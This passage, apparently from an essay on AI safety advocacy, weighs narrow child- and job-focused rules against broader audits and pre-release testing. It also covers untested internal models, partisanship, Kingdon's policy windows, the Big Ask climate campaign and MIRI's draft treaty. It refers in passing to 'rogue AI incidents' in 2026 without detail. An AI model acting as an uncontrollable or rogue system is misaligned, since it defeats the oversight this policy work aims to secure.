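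A harder problem is that if the public cared mainly about jobs or children, politicians could pass narrow measures and then say they had dealt with AI. Fear for children can lead to age limits on chatbots, and fear for jobs to retraining schemes. Both might be worthwhile, but neither would stop a company from building an AI system it couldn't control. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this danger and want campaigners to push for broader measures, such as independent audits and tests before release.

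The details of those measures matter too. Suppose that, after a teenager's suicide, a legislature requires safety tests before a company releases a chatbot. The company could keep its most capable model for its own researchers without testing it. Leicht warns that keeping advanced models inside companies can look like a victory for safety while making things worse. A rule that also covered models in internal use would close this gap, but worried parents have little reason to ask for it, so officials need advice from someone who understands the extinction risk when they write the law.

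Public campaigns can also make an issue partisan. If a president adopted "pause AI" as a slogan, many of his opponents would start to dislike the idea. In her meetings with British politicians, García Martínez found that party mattered less than personal background, such as an interest in computer science or environmental problems. But politicians in a private briefing aren't competing with an opponent. The American parties fought over data centres anyway, so staying out of public debate wouldn't have kept AI out of party politics. Campaigners can still recruit allies in both parties before an election makes it harder.

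### Being ready when attention comes

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in a 1984 book why public attention and expert work need each other. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and found that specialists develop proposals for years while the public worries about other things. Now and then a disaster or a change of government makes politicians want to act, and advocates who have a proposal ready can present it as a solution to the current problem. Kingdon called this opening a *policy window*. It usually closes quickly, so advocates who start drafting after it opens may not finish in time.

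Suppose politicians are willing to act on AI in one year out of five, and experts have a workable bill ready in one year out of five. If the two are unrelated, both happen in one year out of 25. Doubling either chance makes it two years out of 25, and doubling both makes it four. But a field that already has a good bill gains little from a second one, and would do better to work on getting attention.

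Friends of the Earth sought to persuade both the public and politicians in its Big Ask campaign, one of eight campaigns that the assessment of ControlAI used for comparison. In 2005 it helped draft a bill that would commit Britain to cutting its carbon emissions, then got its supporters to lobby their MPs. More than 400 of the 646 MPs signed a motion in favour. The main parties were competing for voters who cared about the climate, and in 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act with only a handful of votes against. The campaign had already put the idea of carbon budgets into a bill, so the public didn't need to understand it.

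A window for AI seems to have opened in 2026. In the autumn, amid the rogue AI incidents and the calls for a slowdown, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. It had prepared for this by publishing a draft treaty with the book in 2025, then a fuller draft agreement. But that December it was only starting to turn these into what it called "shovel-ready" packages, with the exact legislative steps a worried politician could take.
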